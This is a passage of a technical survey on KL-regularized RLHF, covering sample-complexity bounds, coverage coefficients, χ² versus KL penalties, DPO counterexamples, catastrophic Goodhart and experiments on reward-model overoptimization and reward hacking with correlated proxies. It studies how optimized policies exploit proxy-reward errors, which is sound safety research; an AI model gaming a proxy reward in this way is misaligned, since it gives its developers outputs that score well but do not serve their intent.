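To keep the loss gq below ε, it is enough to make both terms at most ε/g. In the 1% example, this means choosing

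β ≈ g/L and ε′ = ε/L, where L = log(730 g/ε),

and the fast rate then gives about L²/(gε) samples. With g = 1, a target of 0.01 allows β = 0.089 and takes about 12,500 samples before constants. A target of 0.001 allows β = 0.074 and takes about 182,000. Making the target ten times stricter thus multiplies the sample count by about 15, compared with 100 under the general conversion.

The gap makes a fast rate possible for unpenalized reward, but an ordinary learner benefits from the gap even more. Suppose the reward noise has a variance of 1 and the learner can choose either action directly. It can then sample each action 28 times and pick the one with the higher average, which gives an expected loss below 0.001. Ji and colleagues trace logarithmic ordinary regret in bandits back to Lai and Robbins in 1985, and later work gave finite-time bounds that depend on the gap. If the gap g is as small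 as ε, the formula L²/(gε) becomes L²/ε², so the fast rate disappears. A developer who doesn't know the gap can't tell in advance whether the fast rate applies.

### Fast rates from a fixed dataset

Several 2026 papers study offline learning, in which the learner has only a fixed dataset. The number of samples needed depends on coverage, or how often the data contain the actions that the target policy would choose. A common measure is the single-policy coverage coefficient C*, the largest ratio of an action's probability under the tilted optimum to its probability under the policy that generated the data. Single-policy coverage requires the data to cover only the tilted optimum, whereas earlier fast rates required coverage of every policy the learner might consider.

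Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, give nearly matching upper and lower bounds when the reference policy generated the data. With S prompts, A actions and n samples, the best achievable penalized suboptimality is about

S A C* / (βn) when β is at least √(SAC*/n), and √(SAC*/n) when β is smaller.

The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a margin from each estimated reward before computing the tilted policy. The margin is larger for actions that are rarer in the data.

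C* depends on β because it is defined using the tilted optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most exp(1/β) and can be close to that limit. If the reference policy answers a hard prompt correctly once in a million attempts, then at β = 0.2, C* is 148 and the tilted optimum is correct 0.015% of the time. At β = 0.05, the tilted optimum is correct 99.8% of the time, but C* is about a million. In the fast regime, the bound then requires about 27,000 times as much data for the same penalized suboptimality. The bound requires little data at β = 0.2 because the target policy still almost never answers correctly.

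*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends the 1/ε rate to Q-learning, which updates its estimate of each action's long-term value one observation at a time. Without pessimism, the bound for a problem with H steps contains a factor of exp(H(H+1)/β), which is about 10 trillion for five steps at β = 1. The pessimistic version removes this factor, and its bound is proportional to H⁷SAC*/(βε), where S now counts states. The data may also come from a policy other than the reference, provided they include every action the reference policy could take in the states the tilted optimum visits, because the tilted optimum gives each of those actions some probability.

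*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate under a similar coverage condition for a penalty that measures KL divergence in the opposite direction. This rate also slows as the penalty weakens. The proof relies on a special property of the logarithm, and the paper shows that the quadratic growth the proof uses can fail for other strictly convex penalties.

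## Errors that come from limited data: coverage and the choice of divergence

A reward function learned from a fixed dataset tends to be least accurate for responses that are rare in the data. Training a policy on this reward function makes the problem worse, because the policy moves toward responses with overestimated rewards.

Suppose people compare pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy π_ref. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that they prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in true reward r. A developer fits an estimate r̂ to n comparisons. The comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so let err(y) be r̂(y) − r(y) minus its average under π_ref, and let s be the root-mean-square of err under π_ref. If the candidate reward functions include the true one, s² shrinks roughly as 1/n.

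### From the reference policy to the trained policy

Suppose r̂ is exact except that it overrates one response, B, by 1, and the reference policy gives B once in a million attempts. Then s is 0.001, and a dataset of ten thousand comparisons will probably not contain B at all. But if a policy gives B 10% of the time, the average error of r̂ under that policy is 0.1, a hundred times s.

To bound this growth for any policy π, rewrite the average error under π as an average under the reference policy, then apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

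E_π[err] = E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref) · err ] ≤ sqrt( E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] ) · s = s · sqrt( 1 + χ²(π || π_ref) ).

The last step uses the definition of the χ² divergence,

χ²(π || π_ref) = Σ_y (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y) = E_π_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] − 1.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves this bound for prompts and responses together, so the bound also covers a change in the prompts.

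KL divergence can stay small while χ² becomes enormous. In the table, there are only two outcomes, B and everything else, and π always gives B 10% of the time:

| Probability of B under π_ref | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.8 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.52 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |

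Making B a hundred times rarer adds only 0.46 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies χ² by about 100. This is because KL is the average under π of the logarithm of the probability ratio, while 1 + χ² is the average of the ratio itself.

Long responses can have a large χ² even without a single very rare outcome. At a KL of 0.01 nats per token, χ² per token is about 0.02. Over 500 independent tokens, 1 + χ² grows to about 20,000 even though KL is only 5 nats, so the error could grow by a factor of 141.

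### Coverage for one comparator and for all policies

The quantity C(π) = 1 + χ²(π || π_ref) is a coverage coefficient, equal to the average of the probability ratio π/π_ref under π. It is 1 for the reference policy and at most n for best-of-n sampling. In the 1% example, it is 100 for the reference policy restricted to correct answers. The offline results above used the largest probability ratio instead, which is never smaller than this average.

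Now let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimated reward, and let π' be any comparator. Applying the error bound to both policies gives

E_π'[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ s sqrt(C(π')) + s sqrt(C(π̂)).

The first term is small if the data cover the comparator. But π̂ depends on the errors in r̂, so without further control, bounding the second term requires a bound on C(π) for every policy the learner might choose, a condition called all-policy coverage. If the learner can choose any policy, the largest C(π) is one over the reference probability of the rarest response.

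A single-policy guarantee depends only on C(π'). It implies that the learner does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, including the reference policy. Such guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty.

### Using χ² as the penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to serve as this allowance, and that a χ² penalty is strong enough. A simplified version of their argument takes a learner that maximizes E_π[r̂] − βC(π). Its loss relative to π' is at most

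s sqrt(C(π')) + βC(π') + [ s sqrt(C(π̂)) − βC(π̂) ].

The bracket is at most s²/(4β), however large C(π̂) is, because the penalty eventually grows faster than the possible error. With β = s / (2 sqrt(C(π'))), the total is 2s sqrt(C(π')). If s = 0.01 and C(π') = 100, the loss in true reward is at most 0.2. This bound already applies to reward without the penalty, so there is no KL term to convert.

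With a KL penalty, the bracket becomes s sqrt(C(π̂)) − β KL(π̂ || π_ref), which can be very large. In the last row of the table, the possible error is 1,000 × s, but the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.15.

The best β depends on the comparator's coverage, which developers may not know. Setting β = s/2 without that knowledge raises the bound in the example from 0.2 to about 0.6. Huang and colleagues show that a single value of β can achieve the better rate for all comparators, but they don't know how to find it from data.

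Their algorithm, χPO, modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference data without training a separate reward model. DPO uses the tilted-optimum formula to express the reward as β log z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where z = π/π_ref. χPO replaces log z with z + log z and clips extreme values. The replacement corresponds to penalizing the sum of KL and half of χ² as defined here. The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero, which the derivation needs.

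For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum under this mixed penalty raises no response's probability by more than a factor of order 1 + 1/β. The limit for a KL penalty is exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million.

The theorem for χPO assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimum of the mixed objective, and that the rewards implied by the policies have a bounded range. The bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. For general preferences, which may not be consistent with any reward function, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee.

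### What the counterexamples cover

The simpler of the two counterexamples has one prompt and four responses. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe response, whose true reward is 0.5. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a fourth response the rest of the time. The learner is told that one rare response has a reward of 1 and that the other rare response and the fourth response have a reward of 0, but not which rare response has the reward of 1.

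For large n, the data contain neither rare response about 13.5% of the time. The two candidate reward functions then fit equally well, and the example assumes that the learner picks the wrong one. The safe response is still a well-covered comparator, with a coverage coefficient of 2. With n = 1,000, DPO's policy in this event is:

| β | Probability of the wrong rare response | True reward |
|---|---|---|
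| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 0.072 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.145 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.37 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 0.25, so at β = 0.05 training makes the model much worse. With the same β and the same wrong reward function, a model trained with the mixed penalty gives the wrong rare response only 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003 relative to the safe response.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss in this example stays above a constant for every β up to 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here. But at the larger value β = 1/log n, or 0.145, a direct calculation gives a loss of about 1/√n, the same rate as the guarantee for χPO.

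Their second counterexample closes this gap by adding an equally likely prompt, for which the safe response is better than the others by only log 2/(2 log n). A large β makes the policy too cautious to exploit this small difference. With probability at least 0.06, the loss relative to always giving the safe response is then at least

- 1/16, if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and
- log 2 / (16 log n), if β is larger.

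The second bound only halves, from 0.006 to 0.003, when the number of comparisons n grows from a thousand to a million. A bound with a 1/√n rate would shrink by a factor of about 32. The rewards and the reference policy change with n, so the result concerns the worst case for each dataset size. It doesn't prove that DPO fails to learn a fixed problem as data accumulate.

The result covers plain DPO and DPO+SFT, a variant that adds a term for imitating responses from the reference policy, at any weight on that term. It also applies to two-stage training that fits the same reward function and then optimizes the KL-penalized objective exactly, because this produces the same policy. It does not cover an earlier KL-penalized method that chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over plausible reward functions, which has a single-policy guarantee. DPO+SFT reverses the order of the maximization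 over policies and the minimization over reward functions, which is valid for convex reward classes but not for the two-function class in the counterexample.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a standard summarization dataset, starting from Pythia-1B, a small open model. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset used for supervised fine-tuning. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

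| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the two methods performed almost equally, with a difference within the standard errors. χPO was much less sensitive to a small β and to long training. Part of this advantage may come from a stronger penalty, since χPO's policy stayed closer to the reference at the same β.

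The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the main theorem. The researchers tuned two extra parameters in χPO's penalty to stabilize training. In five of the six settings, they chose a divergence between KL and χ² in strength. They report that such divergences also give single-policy guarantees, but with slower rates.

### Where methods with a KL penalty have guarantees

Under strong coverage, where the reference policy covers every policy the learner could choose, even an algorithm without pessimism has a useful bound. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a weaker condition, which limits the probability ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The weaker condition may help little when the policy class is unrestricted. In the one-in-a-million example, the largest possible ratio is a million, and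 a policy just 1.06 nats from the reference has a ratio of 100,000.

A heavy penalty can also guarantee coverage, because a tilted policy's probability ratios are at most exp(1/β), which is only about 2.7 at β = 1.

**Online data.** A learner that can collect new comparisons during training is less dependent on the reference policy's coverage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show that a policy with low penalized suboptimality ε must cover the tilted optimum. For rewards between 0 and 1 and policies whose log ratios to the reference are at most 1/β in size, the coverage coefficient of the tilted optimum, measured against that policy, is at most

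1 + κ ε/β, where κ is roughly exp(2/β).

As an online learner approaches the optimum, its responses become suitable data for learning it. Applying a pessimistic offline method to that data eventually gives an error of order 1/√T after T rounds. This error does not scale with the number of possible responses, but its constant can be very large. At β = 1, κ is 9.3, so ε = 0.01 gives a coverage coefficient of at most 1.09. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a coefficient below 2 requires an ε of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

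A learner can keep the KL penalty and get its pessimism from another source. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into several subsets and train a modified DPO policy on each. Their algorithm, PEPO, then takes the lowest of the policies' rescaled probabilities for each response and normalizes the results. A response therefore needs support from every policy to become likely.

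PEPO has a single-policy guarantee on the penalized objective for every β, and it doesn't require knowing which policy generated the data. One form of the bound does not grow as β shrinks, so by the comparator inequality a developer can make the remaining loss in reward, β KL(π' || π_ref), as small as desired by lowering β.

The theorem applies only to problems with finite tables of prompts and responses, and its sample count grows with the square of the number of responses. For 100 prompts and 1,000 possible responses, it requires about 75 ensemble members at 95% confidence. In the main language-model experiments, two or three members worked well, and the researchers combined them token by token instead of using the exact rule.

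On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, PEPO's best win rate against the initial model was 76.1% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. For Mistral-7B, the respective figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Other language models wrote the training responses, which violates χPO's assumption that the responses come from the reference policy.

More informative labels reduce s without improving coverage. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds ratings of how much better the preferred response is. Accurate ratings improve the error bound, but the bound still contains the all-policy coefficient. Adding a χ² penalty replaces that coefficient with the single-policy one, although the researchers found that this penalty could make training numerically unstable.

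### Sampling, reward shift and clipping

Even for a fixed policy, the penalized objective that developers measure can differ from its value under the true reward. They estimate it from a finite sample of responses, score those responses with r̂, and often clip extreme log ratios when they estimate the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues bound the combined error. With m prompts, k responses per prompt and log ratios clipped to between −τ and τ, the difference is at most, with 95% confidence,

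(1 + 2βτ) ( √(2.19/m) + √(2.19/(mk)) ) + s √C(π) + β E_π[ max(|log(π/π_ref)| − τ, 0) ].

The three parts are the sampling error, the reward-shift error and the clipping error. C(π) now compares the policy's responses with the reward model's training data, and s includes any constant offset in r̂, because an offset changes the value of the objective.

With 10,000 prompts, four responses per prompt, β = 0.1 and τ = 5, the sampling error is at most 0.044. If s is 0.05 and C(π) is 100, the reward-shift term is 0.5, more than ten times that bound. If 1% of responses exceed the clipping threshold by an average of 3, clipping adds only 0.003.

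Evaluating more responses reduces only the sampling error. To reduce the reward-shift term, developers need a more accurate reward model or preference data closer to the policy's current outputs. Raising τ reduces the clipping error but loosens the sampling bound.

Developers often use the same evaluation data to choose among several checkpoints, which weakens the guarantee. If they pick the best of 100 checkpoints fixed in advance, the sampling term in the example rises from 0.044 to 0.066. The reward-shift term is harder to evaluate because s depends on the true reward, which pairwise preferences don't measure directly.

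## Errors that more data does not remove: the tails of the proxy reward

Some errors in a proxy reward persist however many comparisons developers collect. If labelers tend to prefer long answers, a reward model trained on more of their labels predicts that preference more accurately but gets no closer to what the designers wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also mentions labelers who choose responses that only appear to match their intent. In such cases the root-mean-square error s levels off above zero instead of shrinking as 1/√n. The damage from training then depends on the tail of the error, which is how large the error gets on responses the reference policy rarely gives.

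As before, err(y) is the proxy's error r̂(y) − r(y), shifted to average zero under π_ref.

### The Donsker-Varadhan inequality

For any policy π and any function f of the response,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π || π_ref) + log E_π_ref[ exp(f) ].

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. It follows from the formula for the penalized objective: if f is the reward and β = 1, no policy's penalized objective can exceed log Z, which is the last term above. Setting f = t · err for a positive number t and dividing by t gives

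E_π[err] ≤ KL(π || π_ref)/t + (1/t) log E_π_ref[ exp(t · err) ].

The error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if E_π_ref[exp(t · err)] is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right side is then at most KL/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = sqrt(2 KL)/σ. Therefore

E_π[err] ≤ σ sqrt( 2 KL(π || π_ref) ).

With σ = 0.1, a policy 5 nats from the reference has an average error of at most 0.32. If the error is exactly normal, tilting the reference policy toward high error reaches this bound, so we can't tighten it without further assumptions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to bound how much true reward a policy can gain.

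The scale σ can be much larger than the root-mean-square error s. In the earlier example, where the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1, s is 0.001 but the smallest valid σ is 0.19, because the definition of σ has to cover large values of t, where the rare response dominates. Any error with a range of 1 has a σ of at most ½, but the resulting bound reaches 1 at 2 nats and becomes uninformative, since the error's range is already 1.

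Combining this bound with the comparator inequality gives a guarantee on true reward. A policy with penalized suboptimality ε on the proxy gains at least β KL − ε in proxy reward over the reference policy. Subtracting the largest possible error leaves a true gain of at least β KL − σ sqrt(2 KL) − ε. The worst case is KL = σ²/(2β²), so

E_π[r] ≥ E_π_ref[r] − σ²/(2β) − ε.

At σ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, training can therefore reduce the true reward by at most 0.05 + ε. At β = 0.01, the limit is 0.5 + ε. A smaller ε does not change the first term.

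### Heavy-tailed error

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, limiting the KL divergence from that policy does not limit the average proxy reward. For any target M and any positive limit on the divergence, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above M.

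The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these rewards exceeds t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) log(1/p_t), where p_t is the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy. For a heavy tail, log(1/p_t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

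Suppose the proxy exceeds t with probability t⁻² for every t above 1. Rewards above a million then have a total probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this to 10⁻⁵ increases the average reward by at least 10 and costs

10⁻⁵ × log(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) − 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00015 nats.

The same increase requires a far larger KL divergence when the tails are lighter. If the reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean to 11 requires at least 10 − log 11, or 7.6 nats, which is achieved by tilting the distribution into an exponential with mean 11. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, an increase of 10 requires at least 50 nats.

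The true reward barely changes under the heavy-tailed policy. If it is sub-Gaussian with a scale of 1, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can move its average up or down by at most 0.017. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays near the level of the untrained model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem allows the error to depend on the true reward, but the conclusion about true reward holds only if that reward is light-tailed. If rare responses can do enormous harm, a small divergence no longer rules out a large loss.

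The result applies to language models if each new token is simply appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Ordinary training against a reward model meets both conditions.

With a heavy-tailed proxy, the normalizing constant Z is infinite at every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum, ε is undefined, and a penalized guarantee is meaningless. Even in the exponential example, the objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less.

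Real models produce texts of limited length, so the number of possible responses is finite and the objective has a maximum, but that maximum can be just as unhelpful. If we cap the t⁻² rewards at a million, the tilted optimum at β = 0.1 almost always gives a response with the capped reward. Its divergence is 27.6 nats, so the penalty is only 2.8, compared with a reward of a million. The theorem's low-divergence policies are therefore not necessarily the ones training produces. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow, in which case the true reward depends on what the extreme responses are like.

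### Independence and relative tails

Light-tailed error can be harmless even when it is large. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus an independent error, where both are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit. They show that the tilted optimum's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. This requires a tilted optimum to exist at small β, which holds for normal tails but not for exponential ones.

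They also analyze keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches that of unselected ones as the threshold rises, because a very high score is nearly always due to a large error. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed, the average true reward of the selected responses instead grows without limit.

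Independence is a strong assumption, and the result fails under some natural ways of weakening it. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, and the error is light-tailed. But almost all of the highest-scoring responses have a true reward between −1 and 1 and score highly because of the error. The paper gives the limiting true reward under selection as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, because responses near the top of that range are more likely to be selected. With either value, true reward levels off as selection becomes stronger.

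In online discussion of the result, one commenter asked what happens if the true reward is heavy-tailed too. KL divergence then limits neither the error nor the true reward, so the outcome could be a very large gain, a very large loss or anything in between. Predicting the outcome requires an assumption about how the error and the true reward are related. Commenters disagreed about which of the two usually has the heavier tail.

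Another objection was that training must sample the extreme responses to learn from them, so developers could spot them as outliers. This is plausible for current methods, which score each sampled response, if someone checks the highest scores. It would be less reassuring for a model that could work out which responses score highly without sampling them during training.

A limit on the probability ratio π/π_ref bounds the average reward a policy can reach, even when the reward is heavy-tailed. If no response can become more than 10 times as likely, the best policy samples only from the top 10% of responses. In the t⁻² example, this raises the average reward from 2 to 6.3. A KL budget of 2.3 nats allows the same policy but also allows policies with arbitrarily high average rewards. A χ² penalty is stricter than a KL penalty but looser than a ratio limit. The policy with a KL divergence of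 0.00015 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100. However, the error bound based on χ² also requires the error to have finite variance, and an error with a t⁻² tail has infinite variance.

Developers can also bound the reward itself by clipping it. This works if extreme scores are meaningless, but it creates a new error if they reflect real differences in outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping threshold.

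### Tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

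They also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored about 2.6 above the average for Llama's own text, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses.

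This is limited evidence against extremely heavy tails in those two models. A sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about responses much rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy only 10 nats from the reference can concentrate on responses rarer than that. The search reached rarer responses but covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The scores also measure the proxy reward, not its error. A heavy-tailed error could be hidden if a heavy-tailed true reward cancelled it and left the proxy light-tailed, but that would be unusual.

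### Experiments on overoptimization

Light tails have not prevented proxies from failing in practice. In the standard early demonstration, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimized GPT-3-style policies against each proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the policies' scores under the gold model.

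The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = sqrt(KL), two simple formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. According to the formulas, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches a multiple of its value at the peak, which is 4 for best-of-n and about 7.4 for reinforcement learning.

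If the proxy and the true reward were jointly normal under the reference policy with correlation ρ, the true reward of the tilted optimum would rise by ρ σ_r sqrt(2 KL), where σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward. This matches the initial square-root growth, but if ρ were positive, the true reward would never decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where its scores are less closely related to quality. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that error and true reward are dependent, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad.

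Adding an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This finding may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so the divergence at which one method starts to do harm doesn't carry over to another.

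The pattern also appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, measuring quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL.

Aouad and colleagues add the number of comparisons, M. In their model, responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ_r, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The largest possible gain in true reward from a KL budget of K nats is then at most

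σ_r sqrt( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The data limit therefore grows very slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 10%. The formula also suggests that developers should increase the KL budget in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, so this case doesn't establish which form is correct. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root of log M fit significantly better than log M.

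All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a stronger model or judge, so they can't detect errors that the judge shares with the proxy. Those are the errors that more labels from the same source would never correct.

### Stronger penalties when the reward is checkable

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with checkable answers until its validation accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition began to fall. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy did not collapse, but it didn't improve either.

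Correct answers on the training problems had become a poor guide to performance on new ones. This was not a conventional gap between proxy and true reward, because training and validation used the same reward. The researchers attribute the problem to the direction of the divergence: KL(π || π_ref) heavily penalizes giving responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but only lightly penalizes dropping responses that it often gives. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, which is sensitive to dropped responses, and found that it fell much more slowly as β increased.

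Their alternative adds one correct response from the reference policy to each training group and optimizes a mixture of the current and reference policies. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 43.0%, from 37.1% at the best earlier checkpoint. Because they also used AIME 2024 to choose checkpoints, the increase from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025 is better evidence of improvement.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make an assumption about correlation rather than tails. They call a proxy ρ-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 on the states and actions a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a few autonomous cars influence traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes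 under ordinary driving, but the correlation disappears when the cars optimize for speed.

To see what correlation guarantees, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus sqrt(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If a policy raises the average proxy reward by g, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder can fall, and the gain in true reward is at least

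ρ g − sqrt(1 − ρ²) sqrt( χ²(π || π_ref) − g² ).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove this bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, refining an earlier one by Laidlaw and colleagues. It guarantees an improvement only if g is greater than sqrt((1 − ρ²)χ²). If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that raises a response's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 10% has a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats. Yet it must gain at least 6 standard deviations of proxy reward for the bound to guarantee any gain in true reward.

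The bound is conservative because it covers every true reward with the given correlation to the proxy. If the proxy is normal and ρ is 0.8, the guarantee for the tilted optimum becomes negative at about 0.9 nats. But if the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal, the expected true reward keeps rising however large the divergence gets.

In problems with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the χ² penalty to the states and actions that the policy visits, not to its action probabilities alone, because similar action probabilities can lead to very different states. For example, a slightly higher chance of a wrong turn can send a car off the road. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, penalizing divergence in visited states and actions gave a higher true reward than penalizing divergence in action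 probabilities in all four. The χ² penalty was often better than KL and less sensitive to the penalty coefficient.

Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to maximize the lower bound itself, which equals the policy's true reward under the least favorable correlated reward function. In five environments, their policies had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with the earlier method. The guarantee still does not cover anything the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not constrain the true reward there, and it could be arbitrarily low.

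### Changing the objective or limiting movement

A stronger KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, but the policy still optimizes the proxy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that such limits suppress useful improvements and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized." Its method considers every reward function within a fixed distance of the proxy. Instead of maximizing the lowest reward over this set, as standard robust optimization does, it minimizes the largest regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function.

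The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against a proxy that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7% of pairs. No method in the table had an explicit KL penalty. The figures are improvements over the initial policy, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
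| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The two robust methods peaked at nearly the same divergence but with very different gold scores, which supports the claim that the objective matters as well as the distance.

Keeping the policy close to the reference policy also limits the damage from errors nobody has identified. The paper proves that minimizing regret does at least as well as maximizing the lowest reward if the proxy ranks responses correctly. But in the three-response case from the first section, the proxy wrongly ranks C first. If the rewards may differ from the proxy by a total of 0.2, minimizing regret leads the model to answer C 75% of the time and A 25%, for a true acceptability of 0.53. Maximizing the lowest reward splits the answers evenly between C and A and gets 0.65. Both are below the untrained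 model's 0.74, while the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.1 reaches 0.82 because C is rare under the reference policy. The penalty helps here because the reference policy contains information that the proxy lacks.

The regret method also uses KL divergence in practice. Its best version allows for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from the reference, and the paper justifies this with the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. The inequality contains the term log E_π_ref[exp(t |r̂ − r|)], which developers can't measure and the method treats as a constant. If the error is heavy-tailed, that term is infinite and KL divergence no longer bounds the error.

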